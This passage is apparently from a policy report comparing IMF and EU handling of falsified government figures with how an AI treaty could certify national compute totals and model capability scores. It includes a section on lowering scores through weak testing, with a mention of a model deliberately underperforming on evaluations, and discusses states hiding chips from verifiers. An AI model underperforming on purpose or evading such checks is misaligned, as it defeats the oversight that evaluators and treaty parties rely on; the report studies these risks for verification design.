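Argentina's false inflation figures had no automatic consequences at the IMF because the country had no IMF loan at the time. Borrowers receive their loans in instalments, and whether the next one is paid can depend on a figure they report. Members of the European Union (EU) also report two figures with consequences, the government's yearly deficit and its debt, which EU law limits to 3 and 60 percent of GDP. The IMF's loan rules and the EU's limits are the closest existing parallels to a treaty trigger, and governments have misreported figures under both.

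### How a figure releases an IMF loan

An IMF loan programme sets performance criteria, conditions that a borrower must meet before it can draw the next instalment. Typical criteria are a minimum level of foreign reserves and a maximum budget deficit. A technical memorandum attached to the programme defines each figure in detail, including which deposits count as reserves, so the two sides settle most definitions before any payment depends on them.

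If a country misses a criterion, the payments stop unless the Board grants a waiver. The Board may grant one if it is satisfied that the programme will still succeed, perhaps because the deviation was minor or the government is correcting it, as the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline explains. In a 2009 paper, the IMF considered a softer system in which a missed target would not stop payments by itself and the Board would judge the country's progress as a whole, but it kept its numerical criteria. A softer system would give governments less reason to falsify any single figure, but it would also let the Board be more lenient.

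Malawi overstated its reserves on three dates in 2018 and 2019, according to Reuters. It had counted money that existed but that the central bank could not freely spend: deposits already pledged and assets obtained through short-term swaps.

A state near a compute trigger could do the reverse. It might disconnect 60,000 H100e in December, report them as in storage on 31 December, and reconnect them in January. The invented clause would miss this because it counts chips on only one day of the year. A treaty could instead use the year's highest total, although the certifier would then need monthly records from data centres.

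### Repayment or a waiver

The IMF calls a loan instalment from its general resources a purchase, because the borrower buys foreign currency with its own. If the country qualified only because of a false figure, the purchase is "noncomplying". The IMF's guidelines normally require the country to repay the money within 30 days of the Board's decision, unless it gets a waiver. Under the IMF's *Failure to Meet a Repurchase Expectation and Use of Fund's General Resources* (1985), a country that fails to repay as expected cannot get a new loan from the general resources.

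A country may have to repay the IMF early even if nobody lied. The Dominican Republic misreported its public-sector balance and new foreign borrowing for 2003. The IMF's Board blamed administrative weaknesses and was particularly concerned about the size of the revisions, according to Scoop's *Review of Dominican Republic Noncomplying Purchase*. It still granted a waiver because the government had taken corrective measures. Malawi also received a waiver. Waivers make sense when early repayment would deepen a crisis, but a government that expects one has less to fear from being caught misreporting.

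False figures reported under a loan can also breach Article VIII, Section 5. According to the IMF's guidance note, misreporting generally breaches the article if the loan came from the general resources or if members have to report that type of data anyway. Misreporting under a loan from one of the IMF's trusts, which lend on easier terms, is not in itself a breach. When both sets of rules apply, the Managing Director sends one letter covering both, and the country normally has to correct its data faster than in an ordinary case. The capacity defence should rarely help a borrower, because staff are supposed to design each programme around what the country can report.

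A compute treaty could copy the principle that a false figure has consequences whether or not anyone is to blame. But a state cannot give back a training run as it can repay money. If it completed a large run while reporting a false total below the trigger, the closest equivalent to repayment would be to hand over the records of that run and let monitors test the resulting model.

### Audits of central banks

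The IMF has had guidelines on misreporting since 1984. According to the chapter *Carrots and Sticks* in its official history, the problem became serious only in the 1990s, when several countries borrowed on the basis of false information, deliberately or through negligence. Two cases drew particular attention at the end of the decade. Ukraine had counted money as reserves that it could not readily use, and Russia had used an offshore company in Jersey to make its 1996 reserves look larger.

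In March 2000 the Board introduced safeguards assessments, which examine the central bank of each country that borrows. IMF staff look at five areas:

- the external audit;
- the central bank's legal structure and independence;
- its financial reporting;
- its internal audit;
- its internal controls.

The central bank must publish yearly accounts that an independent auditor has examined under international standards. IMF staff normally finish the assessment before the Board's first review of the loan, and continue to monitor the bank while the country owes the IMF money. Staff check that the bank has a competent auditor rather than auditing it themselves, and they can ask for a special audit of the reserve figures used in the programme.

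An auditor can test figures that a statistician would have to accept. For example, an auditor can write to the foreign bank holding a deposit to ask whether the central bank has pledged it as collateral. However, Malawi overstated its reserves almost two decades after these assessments began, so they don't prevent every overstatement.

For compute, the nearest equivalent would be an independent audit of each large data-centre operator's chip records. The auditor could compare serial numbers with invoices, visit a random sample of halls, and ask suppliers what they had shipped. Many of the large owners are listed companies whose accounts auditors already examine. An audit could also show which chips were in crates on 31 December. It would be much less useful at military sites, which outside auditors would probably not be allowed to enter.

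### Senegal's undisclosed debt

A sound central bank does not guarantee honest figures from the finance ministry. In June 2023 the IMF approved about $1.8 billion for Senegal (IMF 2023). Senegal shares its central bank with seven other West African countries. A new government took office in April 2024 and announced in September that it had uncovered misreported debt. The IMF then froze the programme, according to the Malaysian newspaper The Sun.

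In October 2024 IMF staff visited Dakar to discuss the findings of Senegal's finance inspectorate, which covered 2019 to early 2024 (IMF 2024). In February 2025 Senegal's Court of Auditors put central government debt at the end of 2023 at 99.7 percent of GDP, compared with the 74.4 percent the previous government had reported. The IMF (2025) later put total public debt at the end of 2024 at 132 percent of GDP, but that figure also covers more of the public sector.

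The IMF estimates Senegal's undisclosed debt at more than $11 billion, while some analysts say $13 billion, according to Reuters' *IMF, Senegal Strike Lending Agreement* (2026). Africanews (2026) reported in March that investors call it the largest hidden debt ever in a country with an IMF programme. The current government accuses former president Macky Sall's administration of concealing the debt, but Sall has denied this.

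The decision about the money Senegal had already received took longer than the freeze. In August 2025, the head of the IMF's mission said that talks on corrective measures would take a few more weeks. In April 2026, the two sides still disagreed about basic numbers. Senegal expected a 2026 deficit of 5.4 percent of GDP, while the IMF expected 6.2 percent (Polity 2026).

On 1 September 2026 IMF staff and Senegal's government agreed on a new three-year loan of $2.2 billion, subject to the Board's approval. The IMF wanted "decisive corrective measures" to support Senegal's request for a waiver (Africanews, 2026). On 12 November an IMF spokeswoman said Senegal still had to complete those measures, finalise a budget in line with the agreement and obtain financing assurances from its partners (Camara, *Prêt de 2,2 milliards de dollars*, 2026). Six days later Senegal's parliament rejected the 2027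 budget by 126 votes to 18. The majority party called the budget's figures inconsistent (allAfrica, *Sénégal*, 2026).

More than two years after the disclosure, the Board had therefore neither granted a waiver nor demanded early repayment. The 30-day limit had not started, because it runs from the Board's decision rather than from the discovery. The IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal* explains that the Board will decide on the waiver only once the government has dealt with the causes of the misreporting and developed policies for a new programme. This gives the IMF influence over reforms such as centralised debt management, but it also allows a dispute over next year's budget to delay a ruling on false figures from years ago.

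Senegal's new government made the discovery public before the IMF did, even though the IMF was lending to the country and reviewing its finances. The government has had to manage without the frozen loan. The IMF praised its openness, but other governments might conclude that they would lose less by keeping a predecessor's secret. A compute treaty could reduce this problem by exempting a state from any further penalty if it discloses that an earlier figure was false. The state would still face the stricter duties if its corrected total was above the trigger.

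In September 2026 the IMF also published one of its now rare assessments of statistical methods, covering Senegal. XOL Africa's *IMF flags gaps in Senegal's economic statistics* (2026) reports that the IMF found the country's economic statistics broadly met international standards, but that public-sector and fiscal data had weaknesses in coordination, coverage and reliability. As in the invented compute grades, the overall verdict was fairly good, but the figures that mattered most had weaknesses.

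### Eurostat can replace a government's figure

EU governments send their deficit and debt figures to Eurostat before 1 April and 1 October each year, and Eurostat publishes them about three weeks later. If a deficit is above 3 percent of GDP, the European Commission, the EU's executive, normally writes a report. Finance ministers in the Council of the EU then decide whether the deficit is excessive and set a deadline for correcting it. Countries that use the euro can face fines.

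Only the start of this procedure is close to automatic. In 2003 the Council put the cases against France and Germany on hold, and in 2016 it set fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, which had missed their deficit targets. Governments have less room to bargain over the figures themselves, because Eurostat has powers that the IMF lacks.

Eurostat can publish a figure with a reservation, a public statement that it doubts the figure's quality. It can also amend the figure and publish its own. Around 2010, for example, Eurostat repeatedly amended Britain's deficit because Britain had spread the income from selling mobile-phone licences over many years, while Eurostat's rules treated it as a single sale. The change added only about 0.1 percent of GDP to each year's deficit, and Eurostat did not need to accuse anyone of dishonesty to make it.

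The EU deficit procedure is much closer to certification than the IMF's yearly review is. When IMF staff disagreed with China about its government debt, they printed both figures. The EU procedure uses the figure that Eurostat publishes, even if the government prefers another.

The timing would also suit the invented compute clause. A state would report by 31 March and the certifier could publish its result around 21 April, more than two months before the stricter duties began. But Eurostat can work this fast because its staff visit national offices between reporting dates and settle many questions in advance. A compute certifier would probably need several years to become as fast.

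### Greece's false deficits

Greece joined the euro in 2001 based on a reported 1999 deficit of under 2 percent of GDP. In 2004 Eurostat and the Greek authorities revised that figure to 3.4 percent, above the limit, and the 2003 figure from 1.7 to 4.6 percent. Among other errors, Greece had recorded too little military spending and too large a surplus in its social security funds.

The Commission then asked for stronger powers to check national accounts. In 2005 governments agreed to a limited version that allowed visits to examine methods in depth only where Eurostat saw substantial risks or problems. Eurostat visited Greece repeatedly and published several reservations about its data, but the problem returned on a larger scale. In early October 2009 Greece projected a deficit of 3.7 percent for that year. Later that month a newly elected government raised the figure to 12.5 percent, and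 by November 2010 it was 15.4 percent. Greek prosecutors later pursued the statistician who had overseen the final correction.

In a January 2010 report, the Commission blamed poor methods, weak institutions and deliberate misreporting. A recession and an election also increased the 2009 deficit, so false data only partly explain why the projection was wrong. Still, Eurostat had warned readers for years through its reservations, but these did not give it the evidence to correct the figures.

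Governments widened Eurostat's access in 2010, so it can now examine the accounts of ministries, regions, municipalities and social security funds, including the detailed records behind them. A 2011 regulation let the Commission investigate suspected misreporting by euro members, and let the Council fine them up to 0.2 percent of GDP for misrepresenting their figures intentionally or through serious negligence.

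### Fines on Spain and Austria

| | Spain | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the fine | July 2015 | May 2018 |
| Region | Valencia | Salzburg |
| Conduct punished | Regional controllers failed for years to record health spending | Weak regional controls let the budget unit conceal financial transactions |
| Amount misreported | About €1.9 billion | About €1.2 billion |
| Fine | €18.93 million | €26.82 million |
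| Fine as a share of that amount | 1.0 percent | 2.3 percent |

In both cases a regional government produced the error, but the EU still fined the country for serious negligence. Spain challenged its fine, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld it in 2017. A compute treaty could likewise hold a national government responsible when a province or ministry leaves chips out of its returns, even if the national government says it was misled.

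To set a fine, the Commission starts at 5 percent of the misreported amount and adjusts for factors such as intent and cooperation. For Spain, 5 percent would have been about €95 million, and the final fine was a fifth of that. The legal maximum was roughly €2 billion.

Such fines would be too small to deter a state from hiding chips. At 2025 prices, the 110,000 H100e missing from a report of 940,000 would cost about $3.4 billion. At the rates that Spain and Austria paid, the fine would be between $34 million and $77 million. A government that had spent billions on chips might willingly pay that for a year without monitors. Sending monitors while the case was still open would be a stronger deterrent.

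### Do governments misstate figures strategically?

Known cases can't show how common false figures are, because successful ones stay hidden. Michalski and Stoltz (2013), in *Do Countries Falsify Economic Data Strategically?*, looked for statistical traces of them. They used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many sets of numbers that range over several orders of magnitude. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is

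log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*).

About 30.1 percent should therefore begin with 1 and only 4.6 percent with 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly.

Michalski and Stoltz applied the test to balance-of-payments data, which record a country's transactions with the rest of the world. They grouped countries by how much each stood to gain from reassuring investors. The data fitted the law poorly in several groups with a strong motive, including countries with fixed exchange rates and countries with large net foreign debts. The fit was also poor for countries with weak institutions.

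The pattern is consistent with strategic misreporting but does not prove it. Rounding, rough estimates and changes of method can also distort first digits, and countries with weak institutions probably have more of all three. The test cannot identify which figure is false, and a careful forger could pass it. *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2011) found that Greek data deviated most from Benford's law among euro members. That is encouraging for the method, though the Greek figures were already widely known to be unreliable.

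A certifier could not apply Benford's law to a national compute total, because the law describes the first digits of many numbers and the total is only one. Thousands of accurate returns from data centres might also fail the test, because operators buy chips in standard racks and build halls to standard sizes.

Von Hagen and Wolff (2006) used a more practical method in *What do deficits tell us about debt?*, comparing deficits with changes in debt. A government's debt should normally rise by about the amount of its deficit. If debt rises by €10 billion and the reported deficit is €6 billion, something else, such as a loan to a state company, must explain the other €4 billion. Von Hagen and Wolff found that after the EU adopted its deficit rules, governments used such items to keep reported deficits down. In the draft compute schedule, the amounts in storage or retired would play the same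 role. A certifier should look closely if they grew whenever a state approached the trigger.

Evidence also suggests that the direction of the error changes with the incentive. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martínez, 2022) compares official growth with the increase in night-time light that satellites recorded. For the same increase in light, authoritarian governments reported more growth than democracies. The gap appeared only after countries had become too rich for a World Bank programme of cheap loans and grants. Until then, a government that exaggerated its income risked losing the money. Light is a rough measure of output, but poor statistics alone do not easily explain the result.

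### Too few chips or too many

Under the invented clause, most of the pressure would be to underreport, and it would be strongest for states just above 1 million H100e. A state with 300,000 would gain nothing by hiding chips, and the United States, with perhaps 14 million, could not plausibly hide enough. But a state with 1,050,000 would have to leave out only 5 percent to fall below 1 million.

Other clauses would give states reason to overstate their figures. For example, a treaty might freeze each state's stock at its first reported total. A state with 800,000 H100e would then have reason to report 950,000 and buy the missing 150,000 later. A government would also have reason to exaggerate if chip exporters gave larger quotas to countries with more data centres, or if it wanted to look like a leading AI power.

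Auditors can detect exaggeration much more easily than concealment. If a state claims 950,000 H100e, the auditor can pick entries from its list and ask to see the chips. An auditor could likewise check each of the doubtful deposits in Malawi's reserves, because they were included in the total. Senegal's list of government debt, by contrast, omitted some loans, so an auditor who confirmed every loan on it would have found nothing wrong.

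To find an omission, an auditor has to start from records the state did not compile, such as a lender's accounts or a chipmaker's deliveries. A certifier with Eurostat's powers could demand every ministry's records and replace the reported total when they contradicted it. But it would still need a lead from a supplier, a satellite or an informant to find a data centre missing from those records.

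## Capability scores: what changes when the figure comes from a test

An auditor who doubts a count of chips can ask to see the chips. A capability score, the other kind of figure a treaty could use, doesn't exist until somebody tests a model. It describes one version of one model, not a country, and it depends on the software tools, time and money the tester gives the model.

A score can also jump with a single release. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. Its successor, Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, could do the same for tasks that take about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). World compute grows 2.6-fold a year, so it takes about 11 months to increase by the same factor of roughly 2.4.

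### Forming a national score

Capability scores cannot be added into a national total as chips can, because two models that score 150 points are not equivalent to one that scores 300. A treaty would probably use the score of the best model that any developer in the country has. One company's unreleased model could then change the whole state's obligations, and the certifier would first have to learn that the model existed. The score would also be the same whether one laboratory had such a model or ten did. It would tend to be slightly too high, since the top scorer among several similar models is often the one with the luckiest test results.

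Scoring the best public model would be easier, because anyone can test it. But a state could stay below the trigger while its companies kept their strongest models for their own use. OpenAI already has an internal model stronger than its released ones, and has published a measurement for it.

Someone must decide which country a model belongs to. Epoch AI's capability index lists the country of each model's developer. It gives Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4, and assigns it to the United Kingdom, the home of Google DeepMind. Google is an American company, so a rule based on the parent company would assign it to the United States. Under either rule, a country's score would leave out foreign models that local companies had downloaded and could run on their own chips.

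### The time horizon and how METR calculates it

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon. This is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR's researchers proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Models usually finish much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

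According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gets the human times by paying skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeed. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail.

A curve relates the chance of success, *p*, to the length of the task, *t*. The version of the method that METR (2026) described in March can be written as

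*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Software finds the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Similar tasks form a family, and each task's weight is one divided by the square root of the family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

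Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6. The model has a 70 percent chance of completing a 3-hour task and a 30 percent chance of completing a 48-hour one. It succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), or about 1.2 hours. If a treaty mentioned "the time horizon" without giving the success rate, parties could dispute whether it meant 12 hours or 1.2 hours.

The curve can also give a more reliable model a shorter horizon. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which kept it above 50 percent at longer task lengths. Under a trigger of 10 hours, the state with the more reliable model would have avoided the stricter duties.

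A few tasks can decide the result. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed roughly 60 percent of tasks lasting one to two hours but had a horizon of only 59 minutes. The model had failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

### Reading the error range

METR (2026) gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. To calculate the range, METR's software repeatedly draws a random selection of task families, then of tasks within them, then of attempts at those tasks, and fits the curve again each time. The range contains the middle 95 percent of the resulting horizons. The range mainly shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks were in the test.

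Suppose a treaty imposed stricter duties on models above a trigger of 8 hours, a figure invented for illustration. Opus 4.5 seems to be below the trigger and Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, above it. But both models' ranges include 8 hours (Opus 4.6's runs from 5.3 to 66), so a certifier could not be confident which side of the trigger either model is on. If the duties applied only when the whole range was above the trigger, Opus 4.6 would be exempt. If they applied when any part of the range was above it, Opus 4.5 would be covered, even with a trigger of 20 hours.

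The upper end of METR's range for Opus 4.5's time horizon is more than four times the central estimate, compared with a factor of about 1.5 for most of Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. METR's range also leaves out some errors, including errors in measuring how long tasks take people. METR estimates that a single person's time on a task is usually within a factor of three of the true length, and an expert's guess within a factor of four. Correcting for this might lower the best models' horizons by around 30 percent, though METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 percent.

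### Why measurement is getting harder

In April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that METR's well-known chart might soon be obsolete. By May, METR was warning that its results were unreliable above 16 hours because the test had too few long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new, harder set of tasks. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

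Timing a person on a task that lasts several days is expensive, so times for the longest tasks are more often estimates. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tests on coding and optimisation, so those people are a less useful standard.

The work that matters most for AI research is hard to mark automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a task in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff marked the designs and judged none useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks may be more informative than coding problems with a known answer, but a government that disliked its score could blame the markers.

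### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that needs no human markers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. A model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

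loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

Suppose a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. The natural logarithms add up to −3.22, so the average loss per token is 0.80 and the perplexity is 2.24. This means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.24 equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better.

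OpenAI measured its models on some of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss, also called log-perplexity, of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. The proposal is close to a treaty trigger, but it would bind companies instead of states.

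One advantage of perplexity for a certifier is that the result does not depend on the tools a tester provides, because it measures the model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), perplexity has also remained a good measure of progress while many other tests became obsolete.

The pace of change would still leave little time to act. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one. That estimate is uncertain because it rests on 13 models and, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points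 out, a small amount of test data.

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other splits it into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second is inside the range OpenAI considers transformative. Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but both companies would also have to use the same test passage.

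### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

The most serious is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems, write code and be helpful. Kaplan's examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), include four OpenAI models:

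| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A trigger at a loss of 0.88 would apply to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, and a trigger at 140 index points would do the reverse. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. The index is Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch AI's public index. It relies mostly on internal tests, so outsiders can't easily check it, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

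The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that a developer can change the loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warned that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

The first objection seems decisive against using loss alone, because OpenAI's own models illustrate it. It is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which allowed for other measurements. The third objection is a prediction about how companies would behave, and nobody has tried such a limit. A treaty could reasonably use both a loss and a test score, and apply the stricter duties when a model passed either level.

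### Which IMF instruments fit a test score

Under Article VIII, Section 5, the government has to produce the figure itself. For a test score, this rule would have to be reversed, because a developer who ran its own test would be grading its own product. The duty should be to hand over the model and let the certifier produce the score. The exception for corporate information would have to go, since every score describes one company's product. The capacity defence would also matter less, because a state with no testers of its own could still provide access to the model.

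The SDDS fits better. Its metadata rule would require the tester to publish the model version, the tools, the time and token limits, the number of attempts and the formula. But the tester could not publish most of the tasks, because developers could then train on them. When METR excluded its public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR thought the model was simply good at that type of task. A certifier could release tasks once it stopped using them, so that governments could at least check past results.

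The SDDS rules on revisions are just as useful. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its formula that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some by up to 20 percent, which would cut a 9-hour horizon to 7.2 hours. An earlier change was harder to apply to old results. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available. A statistical office can recalculate old GDP from stored records, but a tester needs the old model to run the new tasks. A treaty should therefore require developers to keep every version that the certifier has tested.

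The IMF's reporting deadlines do not suit capability scores. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow 1.8-fold in the three months that the SDDS allows for reporting GDP, and almost sixfold in the nine months that the default under Article VIII, Section 5 allows for total government debt. The deadline for a score should run from the end of a model's training rather than the end of a quarter.

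The DQAF's principle that the producer of a statistic should be independent applies unchanged to tests. Whoever runs the test should not answer to the developer or to a ministry that wants a particular result. The Article IV review could serve a narrower purpose than it does at the IMF. A yearly visit could examine how a testing office works and whether its error ranges are small enough for the treaty, but it would be far too slow a way to score models.

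The IMF's loan programmes offer the closest precedent, because their technical memorandums define each figure before any money depends on it. A treaty annex could likewise fix the tools and budget for a test. The procedure for false data would also be simpler. The IMF argued with Argentina about its inflation figures for years, whereas a certifier that doubted a score could repeat the test within weeks, as long as it received the same model.

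### Who could run the tests

National AI security institutes could run the tests. The British institute wrote Inspect, a free program for running AI tests. METR describes it as widely adopted, so institutes in different countries could already use it to repeat each other's work. An institute that tested only its own country's models would have the same conflict of interest as a statistical office that counted its own country's chips. Two institutes from other countries could test each model instead, but a government might then worry that a rival was learning how its best model worked.

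Outside evaluators such as METR are more independent of governments, but they depend on companies for access and have limited staff. A test takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says it cannot promise to cover every important model. As of its May 2026 update, it had no time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. A treaty would need an evaluator with the funding and the obligation to test every important model.

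Evaluators can get access to unreleased models, but with conditions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on the removed evidence. Other governments would probably get something similar from a certifier, and would have to trust its judgement.

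Anthropic has since gone further. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes its plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. A certifier would need at least this much access, because it can't calculate perplexity without the raw model, and companies generally sell only the finished one.

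### Lowering a score by testing with little effort

A test score is closer to a minimum than to a measurement of what a model can do, because a model can fail a task it is able to do but can rarely pass one it isn't able to do, unless it cheats. A state or company that wanted a low score could, for example, give the model poor tools, stop each attempt early, leave on the safeguards that make it refuse some tasks, or submit an older version.

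Small changes in a model's success rates would be enough to lower its measured horizon substantially. Suppose worse tools halve the odds of success on every task for the model with a 12-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.6. Its success rate on 3-hour tasks drops from 70 to 53 percent, which might look like an ordinary bad result. But its measured horizon falls to 3.8 hours, less than a third of the true figure.

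Evaluators already take some precautions. METR first tries the model on a small practice set to choose the most suitable tools and fix failures unrelated to ability. After the main test, it checks whether the model had enough tokens and whether it cheated. A model might also underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped the evaluators conclude that this was unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. These checks worked with a cooperative company, but the answers would be weaker evidence if they came from a company trying to stay below a trigger.

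Commercial pressure helps with public models, because companies want customers to see high scores. A certifier could compare its own result with what the company advertises. Nobody advertises a secret model, so the treaty would need stricter rules for those. This one is invented:

> A developer shall give the certifier each new model within 14 days of the end of training and before using it for AI research. The certifier shall choose the tools and the budget. If several testers follow the published method, the highest valid score counts.

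Counting the highest score would remove the benefit of a low-effort test, since a higher score from any other tester could replace it. It would also make false alarms more common, because one of several noisy results will usually be too high. The certifier could limit false alarms by repeating the highest-scoring attempt with new tasks before the stricter duties began. These measures would not help with a model that the developer never submitted. The certifier would have to look for the chips that trained it.

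## Where reported figures need inspection behind them, and who inspects

The IMF has no inspectors who could look for hidden chips. Its staff meet officials, read what the government gives them and check whether the figures agree, but they have no right to enter a bank, a ministry or a warehouse. This can work for inflation and GDP because most governments want roughly accurate figures for their own use and citizens can see prices.

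Proposals for AI treaties assume much less goodwill than the IMF's data rules do. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China each to be able to verify that the other has declared all its computing infrastructure. A government that hides a data centre expects to gain by doing so, and a rule about publishing metadata won't deter it. This is the strongest objection to using the IMF as a model, and it is largely right.

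*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that the compute a state declares is what the state says it is from checking that the state has no large amount of undeclared compute. A treaty body would have to do both. The IMF's methods help with the first check but can do little to find undeclared compute.

### Continuous inspection in the MIRI draft

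The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require a state to register every cluster above 16 H100e, not just report a total. The state would give each cluster's location, the type and number of chips, any serial numbers and the network connections, and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would need the approval of the treaty's technical body to move chips, requested 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction. Monitors would also follow new chips from the factory to installation, so a state could not lose track of them in between.

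States would accept continuous verification at every registered cluster. The methods could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and heat sensors, and reruns of computations the operator had declared. If the technical body still could not tell whether the chips were doing something prohibited, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This reverses the IMF's rule, which gives a member the benefit of the doubt.

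The draft relies on intelligence agencies, sales records, electricity data and whistleblowers to find unregistered clusters. The table gives the draft's assessment of how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find, and how long each would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit it sets for a training run.

| Cluster size (H100e) | Difficulty of finding it | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When the draft expects registration |
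|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | May be quite difficult | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | Year 2 |

These figures are estimates rather than test results. If they are roughly right, a state that hid 110,000 H100e in one building would probably be caught. If it divided them among 110 buildings, satellites might miss most of the sites, but the state would have to supply and staff them all without anyone revealing them. The table also shows a weakness in using any national total as a trigger. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e is only 0.1% of a total of a million, but it could complete a prohibited training run in under two weeks.

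MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft suggests that governments accept these measures in stages. The United States and China would first track their own hardware and share limited information. They would then regularly disclose data on their most important AI systems and give notice of large training runs, and only afterwards negotiate limits that each can verify. Reporting would therefore come before inspection even on the path to a very intrusive treaty.

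### What existing hardware can confirm

Counting chips is much easier than finding out what they compute. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification notes that inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology. A less intrusive method would be to estimate a chip's location remotely, from how long it takes to reply to signals from several servers. However, a well-resourced attacker could extract the secret key that identifies the chip and let another device answer in its place. Remote tracking might therefore work against smugglers but would be unsafe to rely on against a state.

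In their 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues conclude that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

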